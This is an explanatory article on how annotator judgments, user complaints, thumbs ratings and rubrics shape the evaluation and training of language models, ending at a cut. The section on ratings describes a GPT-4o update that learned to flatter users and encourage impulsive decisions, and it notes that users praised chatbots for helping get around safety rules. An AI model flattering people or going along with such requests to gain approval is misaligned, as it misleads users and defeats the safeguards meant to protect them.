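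If annotators give higher scores to confident answers, training on those scores could make models sound more confident without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

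An error list alone won't solve this problem, because the people who missed errors in assertive answers were using one. A translator can always compare a translation with the original text, but a crowdworker reading an unfamiliar claim may have little to judge it by except how assertive the wording is. Giving annotators sources and paying them for the time to check them would probably help more than adding another box for factual errors.

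### Choosing what to collect

A detailed list can make annotators agree and still produce a result that few people would accept. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who sorted television shows into categories of violence. The researchers worked hard on consistency but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Asking how violent each show was overall would have been less precise but would probably have caught the mistake.

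Asking for an overall score doesn't guarantee that annotators will reward merits either. In contrastive ESA, the top band of the scale, from 85% to 100%, is for translations that convey the complete meaning, sound perfectly natural and need little or no proofreading. Annotators who follow that description have only those 15 points to distinguish a brilliant translation from a competent one. The written descriptions may well have helped annotators agree, but they also tie the overall score closely to the absence of faults. Some developers instead use rubrics that award points for merits and deduct them for errors.

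A developer choosing between two translation systems can use ESA, which ranked systems about as well as MQM at a lower cost, but a developer trying to fix a system needs to know what kinds of errors it makes. For chatbot answers, collecting errors and overall scores from separate groups, as Hosking and colleagues did, costs more but lets the developer look for answers where the two conflict. If an answer has a high overall score and a confirmed factual error, readers will probably miss the mistake. If an answer has a low score and no listed errors, the list may lack a category for its problem, or the answer may just be dull.

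## Flagging when harmful outputs become rare

When a developer fixes a model's faults, annotators see fewer bad outputs in the next version. This may change what they count as bad, even if the rating form stays the same. In some experiments, people began to flag milder cases as clear ones became rare, while in others they missed more of the clear cases.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the color range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% for the next three sets of 50, and 6%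 for the rest.

The first group judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200. The second group called more dots blue at the end, including purplish ones they had earlier called "not blue". Their judgments of clearly purple and clearly blue dots changed much less than their judgments of dots in the middle of the range.

The effect persisted when the team told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% in one step. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer dots blue.

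In another variation, the team asked some students to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again. Others got the same instruction and a promise of $10 for the five most consistent participants. Both groups still widened their idea of blue. The regression coefficient for the shift was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction, and 15.3 with the instruction and the prize. Payment may have reduced the shift by about 30% compared with no instruction. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so a larger payment might reduce it further.

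The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students judging 800 computer-generated faces began to see threats in faces they had previously judged harmless. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had already rated for how ethical they were. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a proposal to give participants a plant described as a natural remedy for itching when it would really cause itching.

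Levari and colleagues report these shifts as curves and regression coefficients, not as a percentage of extra flags, so their results show the direction of the shifts more clearly than their practical size. Negativity bias isn't needed to explain the shifts, since they occur even when people are judging whether dots are blue, which involves nothing negative.

### The opposite result in searches

Researchers studying security and medical screening had already found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

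Experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked 78 people, 24 of whom had checked IDs professionally, to compare faces with photos on ID cards. Both the professionals and the non-professionals accepted a larger share of the fakes when only 10% of the cards were fake than when half were.

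Two rates are needed to describe these changes. The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that annotators flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that they flag. Loosening the decision threshold raises both rates, and tightening it lowers both. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

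discrimination = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. A person with a threshold above zero leans towards "no problem", and a person with a threshold below zero leans towards flagging.

### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose 1,000 of a model's 10,000 outputs are harmful, and annotators have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They flag 900 harmful outputs and 450 harmless ones, 1,350 in total. The developer then improves the model until only 100 outputs in 10,000 are harmful. The table shows what happens if the annotators keep the same threshold, loosen it or tighten it.

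| | Before | After, same threshold | After, looser threshold | After, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 900 | 90 | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 450 | 495 | 990 | 188 |
| Total flags | 1,350 | 585 | 1,085 | 268 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 15% | 9% | 30% |

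Discrimination is about 2.9 in every column, so the annotators are equally good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. The threshold is 0.18 at first, −0.18 when looser and 0.62 when stricter.

Harmful outputs fall by 90%, but flags fall by only 20% with the looser threshold. The change of threshold accounts for about half of this gap. Even with a constant threshold, flags fall by only 57%, because annotators still wrongly flag 5% of the many harmless outputs.

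With the stricter threshold, flags fall by 80%, the closest to the real improvement. But the annotators now miss 20 harmful outputs, compared with 10 under their original threshold. A flag count can therefore follow a model's progress more closely while annotators catch less of the remaining harm.

A developer who knows both rates can estimate the prevalence from the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

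With a constant threshold, 585 flags give an estimate of (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. If annotators have loosened their threshold and the developer still uses the old rates, 1,085 flags give an estimate of 6.9%. The developer would conclude that the rate of harmful outputs had fallen by less than a third, when it had fallen by nine-tenths.

A shift in threshold can also reverse the ranking of two models if different annotators rate each one. Suppose model A produces harmful outputs 10% of the time and gets 1,350 flags at the original threshold. Model B produces them 5% of the time, but its annotators see fewer harmful ones and adopt the looser threshold. They flag 475 harmful outputs and 950 harmless ones, 1,425 in total, so B looks worse although it is harmful half as often. Shuffling both models' outputs together would help, because annotators would then judge both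 models with the same threshold.

### How feedback changes the direction

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the two lines of research disagreed partly because searchers often learned whether each answer was right, while the students judging dots did not. They analysed the answers of 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots and 10% of the other 400 came from the blue half of the range.

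When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they received feedback and more if they didn't. In the team's pilot, the threshold for calling a dot blue became 1.2 standard deviations stricter with feedback and 0.6 looser without it.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can observe about their own answers. In the example of 10,000 outputs, false alarms make up 450 of the annotators' 550 errors (82%) at first, and 495 of their 505 errors (98%) after the model improves, if their threshold stays the same. Someone who is told about every error will then hear almost only about harmless outputs they flagged, and may respond by flagging less. Someone without feedback notices only that they keep answering "no". They may suspect they are missing something and start to answer "yes" more often.

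In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people again adopted a stricter threshold when they got feedback. Without feedback, they loosened it only if they hadn't already done the version with feedback.

The loosening is harder to find in more realistic tasks. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people use a medical image labelling app to classify skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. The lesions came in sets of 80, of which either 50% or 20% were melanoma. With feedback, people had a stricter threshold for calling a lesion melanoma when melanoma was rarer. Without feedback, the average threshold was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that could easily be chance.

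In their 2025 study, Lyu and colleagues analysed results from 25 novices and 21 experts with professional experience, mostly medical technologists, who looked for abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter when they received feedback, although the experts shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly.

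The largest average loosening in that study was 0.13, among novices who had not yet done the part with feedback. In the example, a shift that large would raise the number of flags after the improvement from 585 to about 735, well short of 1,085. But the comparison may understate the effect of a large improvement in a model, because abnormal cells were still fairly common in the study, at 20%.

The evidence for stricter thresholds in searches is much more extensive. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for a target among other items. When targets were rare, thresholds were stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while discrimination did not change reliably. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave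 feedback after every trial, but the confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Less precise studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, so the average may be too high.

Feedback explains only some of the conflicting results. In their review of earlier work, Lyu and colleagues note that people can also become stricter without feedback if they know that targets are rare. This may not contradict the failure of warnings in the dot experiments, because the warned students knew only that blue dots would become less common, not how rare they would be. The tasks also differ in that blue and purple have no agreed boundary, while a gun is usually either in a suitcase or not.

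People can also miss rare targets without changing their idea of what counts as one. They may stop looking too soon, or their attention may drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, favor the second explanation. If they are right, telling annotators to lower their threshold for flagging won't help much, but breaks or shorter sessions might.

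### Applying the results to AI outputs

These experiments used dots, faces, shapes, research proposals, ID photos and medical images, so applying their results to chatbot replies is an inference. The research proposals are closest in content, because students read a short text and decided whether it was acceptable. The skin-lesion study is closest in setting, because its participants used a labelling app, many of them to earn money.

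The kind of output also affects whether annotators are likely to flag more or miss more as harmful outputs become rare. Judging a short reply as a whole resembles judging a proposal, and without feedback on their accuracy, annotators may gradually start to flag milder replies. Finding one dangerous step in a long record of an AI agent's actions is more like searching a suitcase, and annotators who rarely find anything may stop reading carefully and miss that step.

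The experiments on tweets offer some indirect evidence. In preliminary results from Eckman and colleagues, annotators judged middling tweets more harshly after milder ones than after worse ones. This fits the idea that people become harsher when they see fewer bad cases, but the researchers varied the order of the tweets, not how common hate speech was. Beck's finding that annotators flag slightly less as a task goes on suggests the opposite effect. In an ordinary project, both effects could occur at once and partly cancel out.

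A more direct test would randomly assign annotators to see either a steady or a falling share of harmful replies, without feedback. Both groups would judge the same borderline replies at the beginning and end. If the flag rate on those replies rose more in the group that saw a falling share, the decline in harmful replies would be the likely cause.

### Seeded items with known answers

Developers can check for drift by mixing in seeded items, which are outputs that experts have already labelled. The share of harmful seeds that annotators flag estimates their hit rate, and the share of harmless seeds they flag estimates their false-alarm rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe a similar check in airports. Software adds fake images of weapons or explosives to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have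 spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

Seeding harmless items is just as useful as seeding harmful ones for detecting a looser threshold. In the example, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%. If annotators judge 400 harmless seeds before the change and 400 after it, that increase would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The hit rate also rises by five points, but with 100 harmful seeds each time, that would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Adding 100 harmful seeds to the improved model's outputs would also double the number of harmful items that annotators see.

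Some of the seeds should be borderline cases. In the dot experiments, judgments changed mostly in the middle of the range, so annotators could pass a test of obvious cases even if their threshold had moved. Experts may disagree about the right answer for a borderline reply, but a developer can detect drift without one by comparing how often annotators flag the same replies early and late in a project, using different annotators each time so that nobody recognises the replies.

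Seeds can also change the behavior they are supposed to measure. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary displays. For about half of the 102 students, one block of 250 ordinary displays also included 50 seeded ones that all contained a T, raising the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the block included seeds.

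A later experiment in the series had two targets, T and O, and one of them appeared in 80% of the seeded displays. Seeding raised the hit rate on ordinary displays from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target seeded more often. For the other target, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% was not statistically significant. Seeds helped even when students got no feedback on them, apparently by making targets seem more common.

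There were too few false alarms to measure the threshold properly. Eye tracking suggested that students looked more at items that resembled the usual seed. If the same applies to chatbot replies, seeds that mostly contain violence may make annotators better at noticing violence but not fraud. The developer would then overestimate how much fraud annotators catch.

Feedback on seeds can also shift the threshold people apply to later items. In the skin-lesion study, Wolfe found that people used a looser threshold after a set with feedback in which half the lesions were melanoma, and a stricter one after a set with feedback in which 20% were. The shifts were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, and showed no sign of fading during the next set or over longer gaps between sets. Sets without feedback had little or no effect on the next set.

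The novices in the blood-cell study showed the same persistence. For those who started with feedback, only 20% of cells were abnormal by the end of that part. In the next part, without feedback, half the cells were abnormal again, but these novices' average threshold was still 0.89. The average was 0.04 at the same prevalence among novices who started without feedback.

Feedback on a set of seeds that is half harmful may teach annotators to expect harm and flag more of the ordinary outputs, while feedback on mostly harmless seeds may teach them to flag fewer. Telling annotators only about the harmful seeds they missed could also make them flag more outputs, since it hides their false alarms. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) used exaggerated reports of misses to make people find more rare targets.

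Sometimes a developer will want this effect, even though it means checking more harmless outputs, because missing a dangerous one can be much worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts to help people find rare targets. The only method that worked was to include bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also increased false alarms.

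Measurements of drift are safer if annotators get feedback during training but not on the seeds used to track it. The developer can include the same sample of the previous model's outputs in every new batch, without telling annotators which ones they are. If annotators flag 12% of that sample in one batch and 18% in a later one, the difference must come from the annotators, their working conditions or chance, because the outputs haven't changed.

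## Complaints and praise in users' own conversations with chatbots

Users judge a chatbot's answers, often without meaning to, when they type "that's wrong", ask again in other words or say thank you. Developers have millions of these conversations and pay nothing for the judgments in them. But unlike paid annotators, users don't have to give a judgment, and their complaints outnumber their praise by a wide margin. This imbalance could come from what users think, what they bother to type or how researchers classify their messages.

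### Four kinds of complaint and one of praise

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend looked for users' reactions to answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in which the user had written more than once, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Users reacted explicitly to an answer in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, 101 times in all.

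| Category | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | Says the answer is wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | 13 |
| Positive feedback | Thanks the chatbot or confirms that it did well | 9 |

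All the categories except the last count as negative, so complaints outnumber praise by 92 to 9, or about ten to one.

The negative categories come from a 2023 study by Dominic Petrak and colleagues. They were studying how users respond to a dialogue system's errors, so they had no reason to include praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added the positive category. They also dropped a category called "ignore and continue", for users who pass over an error, because nobody can recognise it unless someone has already marked the error.

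The instructions to annotators describe all five patterns, including praise, as "user responses subsequent to errors in assistant utterances". An annotator who followed this literally would record a "thank you" only after a mistake. The annotators may well have ignored this wording, but nobody tried a different one, so its effect is unknown.

To search the whole collection, the team gave nearly the same instructions to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to copy out each piece of feedback and name its category. On the hand-labelled conversations, Mixtral marked 134 passages, 58 of which matched one of the 101 human labels. It never labelled praise as a complaint or a complaint as praise. About two-thirds of the million conversations ended after a single answer, so they had no later message to search. From the other 334,319, the team extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about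 15 complaints for every piece of praise.

### Silent users and broad categories

Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't find the ratio surprising, because correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. If they are right, many satisfied users simply leave, and the two-thirds who sent only one message will include some of them as well as some users who gave up.

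Users often say nothing after bad answers too. For comparison, the team cites a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019. The sample contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, so users must have left most of the errors unmentioned. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts messages to ChatGPT by type, notes that thanks often close a successful exchange. It also lists expressions of frustration among the strongest signs that a user will not continue.

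The categories also contribute to the imbalance. A rephrased request counts as a complaint even if the user never says anything was wrong, but building on an answer doesn't count as praise. Someone who gets a poem and asks for a French translation was presumably happy with the poem. The category "Ask for clarification" is even broader. One example in the instructions is "Can you provide a code solution for this?", which could be the next thing the user wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place this category somewhere between praise and complaint.

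If only messages that call the answer wrong count as complaints, the hand-labelled sample contains 31 complaints and 9 pieces of praise, a ratio of about three to one instead of ten to one. Counting users who build on an answer as satisfied would shrink the ratio further and might reverse it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which describes a system that learns from users' reactions, counts them this way. Its scale gives 80 points out of 100 to a result that the user builds on, and moving on without comment counts as no clear verdict.

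Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried a more balanced instruction. They prompted Mixtral to find anything that showed how satisfied the user was and to rate it from 1 to 5, with no categories. The model marked 693 passages, but none matched the human labels, and it often marked the user's original request. These results are too inaccurate to be evidence about the ratio of complaints to praise.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of 372 software developers using a coding assistant at Google, provides better evidence. A language model rated the sentiment of each message after the first in a conversation, on a five-point scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Although the scale was symmetrical, the model rated about 7% of all user messages negative and 1% positive. The imbalance therefore doesn't depend entirely on having four categories for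 complaints and one for praise.

The exact ratio is uncertain, however. When two of the researchers checked a sample, the model's label matched theirs for 75% of neutral messages. If a quarter of all the messages it labeled neutral were mislabeled, those errors would make up about 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as it labeled positive or negative. Negative conversations also lasted around ten turns, compared with six for positive ones, so users who were having trouble had more chances to complain.

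These studies support both explanations but don't show how much each contributes. To find out, a developer could ask a random sample of users, including those who gave no feedback, whether they got what they wanted. Annotators could then label the same conversations under both a broad and a narrow definition of a complaint. Some users wouldn't answer the question, but more would probably answer it than give feedback unprompted.

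### A second collection of conversations

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the same categories to compare LMSYS with WildChat, a dataset of conversation logs from people who were offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange. LMSYS users mostly came to test chatbots, while WildChat users were more likely to have a real task.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 74 LMSYS conversations and 34 from WildChat. The LMSYS conversations were already known to contain feedback, so it is more common in them than in conversations generally. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, and in 30 of the 34, the user's second message counted as feedback. From the fifth message on, 85 of 86 messages did. These proportions are approximate because the published counts don't add up to the stated totals. The paper charts the split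 between complaints and praise without giving an overall percentage, but it describes negative feedback as frequent in later messages and praise as rare. If almost every message is feedback and almost all feedback is negative, the negative categories must include much of the ordinary back-and-forth of getting something done.

For larger samples, the team had GPT-4o-mini detect feedback, using a new prompt with worked examples. On the fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. The older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 27%, and 76% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

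Errors in detection can add to the imbalance. When the model sorted messages into praise, complaints and neither, it found 58% of the complaints, but only 30% of the messages it labeled as complaints actually were. For praise, the figures were 32% and 26%. It therefore reported 1.9 times as many complaints as there were, but only 1.2 times as much praise. With the older prompt, it reported 3.8 times as many complaints and 1.4 times as much praise. These multiples are rough because the sample contained little praise. Still, they fit the 2024 study, where the ratio of complaints to praise was ten to one when messages were labeled by hand and fifteen to one when they were labeled by machine.

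Liu and colleagues then asked whether users were complaining about answers to badly written requests. They scored 1,000 requests of each kind on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Requests | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Followed by a complaint | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Followed by praise | 0.18 | 0.33 |

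Poor requests might explain some of the complaints in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were even worse than those that led to complaints. Many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

Refusals were too rare to explain many of the complaints, although the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues marked them down heavily. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about equally common before complaints, before praise and in the random sample.

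### Training on users' reactions

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons.

But the original models had not been trained to chat, so almost any conversations might have helped. To check, the team trained the largest of the three models on the same number of randomly chosen chats. GPT-4 chose that version over the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. With two other automatic judges, the gaps were four and six points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on conversations of any kind, and the praise added a little. Training on complaints as well raised the win rate by another one to four points.

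Liu and colleagues wanted to use what a complaint said, not just the fact that someone had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the requests that had led to complaints, either from scratch or with the old answer and the complaint in view. They then trained models on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people for testing, and WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users. These are the scores for one model, Vicuna-7B, after training on material from WildChat:

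| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praised answers and away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint produced the best score on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users complain when a chatbot misses something they wanted but didn't say, so a model trained on the corrected answers learns to guess what users want. That could lower its score on WildBench, where the instructions are mostly clear and the model only has to follow them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

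Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback is good and the automatic judges are at fault. They planted errors in sound answers and had two models revise them, with and without a description of how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the description and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. In a test using complaints from real conversations, Gemini dealt with 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen dealt with 53% and 26%.

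Yet a stronger model that judged the revisions often failed to prefer the better one. In real cases where only the revision written with the complaint dealt with the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

The argument is convincing for planted errors, where the right answer is known and human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts (a kappa of 0.81). It is weaker for real complaints, where agreement with human checks was only 0.24. A real complaint also counted as "fixed" if the revision addressed what the user had said, which favors revisions written with knowledge of the complaint.

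The same study also found that many complaints depend on the user's taste or circumstances, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it has to be vegan. A model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the verdicts sampled. A developer who counts every complaint as an error could therefore overstate the number of errors by a factor of two.

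Even when the team told the models only that an answer was wrong, the models fixed 3 and 10 percentage points more of the planted errors than they did with no feedback.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A thumbs-down carries about that much information, and few people click one. In the study of Google's coding assistant, users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues think users lacked the motivation to interrupt their work. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports slightly higher rates for a tool that reviews research papers. Over thirteen weeks, users upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%.

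The votes on that tool were therefore 59% positive, while typed reactions to chatbots were overwhelmingly negative. The comparison is loose because the products and users differ, but the gap may come from what users gain by reacting. A typed correction can get them a better answer, whereas a click gets them nothing, whether they are pleased or annoyed.

The buttons also give little information about users' reasons. Users of the paper-review tool could like or dislike a comment, mark it as resolved, or write a note about the review as a whole. To learn why people disliked comments, the team had to sort the disliked comments itself, and found that 38.5% of them described a problem that didn't exist. Some interfaces could ask users for their reasons, but if the list of reasons appears only after a thumbs-down, the developer learns which faults users found but not what they liked about the responses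 they approved.

With so few ratings, the people who stay silent matter a great deal. Suppose a share *q* of answers satisfy their users, satisfied users click with probability *a*, and dissatisfied users click with probability *b*. If everyone who clicks is honest, then

share of ratings that are thumbs-up = *qa* / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*].

Only the left side is visible to the developer. For the 59% on the paper-review tool, the true share of satisfying comments could be below a half or above nine-tenths, depending on who clicks:

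| Dissatisfied users click | Comments that satisfy |
|---|---|
| Half as often as satisfied users | 42% |
| Equally often | 59% |
| Three times as often | 81% |
| Ten times as often | 93% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive but the true quality was 83%. To produce that gap, dissatisfied users would have to leave ratings about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. Both percentages come from an earlier publication on the same method, and the 2026 paper doesn't include the data behind them.

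In their own experiment, Morandi and Viswanathan simulated sparse user ratings for a public set of answers already scored by GPT-4, making dissatisfied users more likely to respond. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction cut the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when the team supplied rough outside knowledge of how often positive ratings arrive and how heavily negative ones outnumber them. Without it, similar corrections were still wrong by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fit the same ratings. The simulation shows how large the error can be if unhappy users are more likely to respond. It doesn't test whether they are, and the mostly positive votes on the paper-review tool don't settle the question.

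Selective clicking does less harm to comparisons. If *a* and *b* are the same for two chatbots, the one that satisfies more users will also get the larger share of thumbs-up. The ranking can change if the two chatbots' users respond differently, which is likely when people use them for different things. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying an answer, which people often do with a useful fact but rarely in open conversation, even when they enjoy it. A developer who treated every uncopied answer as a failure would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was bad at conversation.

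### What users reward

Collecting more praise to balance data full of complaints has its own risks. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can favor agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new signal, combined with other changes including better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment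 and doesn't estimate how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so this one was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the users had responded well. It has since said it will add such a test.

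Other data suggest that users sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them or for other people. In LMSYS and WildChat, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand moral judgments and personal decisions over to it. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these outcomes received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. Users chose whether to rate, so those who did may not be typical, but a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to score such answers highly.

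## Rubrics with positive and negative criteria, and the judges that apply them

Some developers use a rubric that combines merits and faults in one score. An answer gains points for each positive criterion it meets and loses points for each fault described in a negative criterion. Unlike error-only scoring of translations, this kind of rubric can rank an excellent answer above one that merely has no faults.

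Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The rubric gives 3 points for advising blotting the stain instead of rubbing it, 3 for recommending cold water and mild detergent, 2 for suggesting a test on a hidden patch, and 2 for mentioning professional cleaners. It deducts 6 points for recommending chlorine bleach, which damages wool. A detailed answer meets the first three criteria but suggests bleach if the stain won't come out. A short answer meets only the first two criteria.

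| | Detailed answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Points for merits, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Score without the negative criterion | 80% | 60% |
| Penalty for bleach | −6 | 0 |
| Score with the negative criterion | 20% | 60% |

The negative criterion reverses the order, and any penalty above 2 points would do the same. With a penalty of 10 points, the detailed answer would score −20%, lower than a blank answer.

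### The case for deducting points

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scoring to test four language models on Saudi dialect and culture. Native speakers wrote 31 questions, many of them about expressions that make no sense when taken literally. One phrase that looks like "blue the grocery and come back", for example, means "dash to the shop". Before reading the models' answers, the experts wrote the correct answer to each question and divided it into positive criteria. They then added a negative criterion for every error a model's answer introduced. The positive criteria were therefore the same for all four models, but the negative criteria were specific to each model.

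The team argues that with positive criteria alone, a model would get credit for the correct parts of an answer and no penalty for the harm done by the rest. The argument is strongest for confident mistakes. On a question about an expression from the Hijaz region, three of the four models scored between −18% and −24% because they lost more points for errors than they earned. Without deductions, the lowest possible score would have been zero, the same as for giving no answer.

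However, the positive criteria are fixed in advance, while the number of deductions depends on what a scorer notices. A scorer who reads one model's answers more closely will find more to deduct, and longer answers offer more to object to. The paper doesn't report how well scorers agreed. It also gives no scores without the deductions, so we can't tell whether the deductions changed the ranking.

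The order of the top two models depends on how questions are weighted. Kimi K3 led GPT-5.6 by 53.1% to 52.6% when every question counted equally, but GPT-5.6 led by 54.3% to 52.9% when questions with more points counted for more. The paper nevertheless calls the ranking stable under both methods.

The team also expanded its list of error types from six to nine during the project. One addition was "language mixing", for answers that slip into formal Arabic or English where the question called for Saudi dialect. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues acknowledge that this type wasn't available for the earliest annotations. Scorers may have put early cases under "ambiguous framing", a broad type that covers 174 of the 466 recorded errors. The count of 21 language-mixing errors may therefore be too low. Comparisons between models could also be misleading if scorers had finished one model's answers before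 the new type was added. Re-annotating the early answers with the final list would fix this.

### Ten models on 809 criteria

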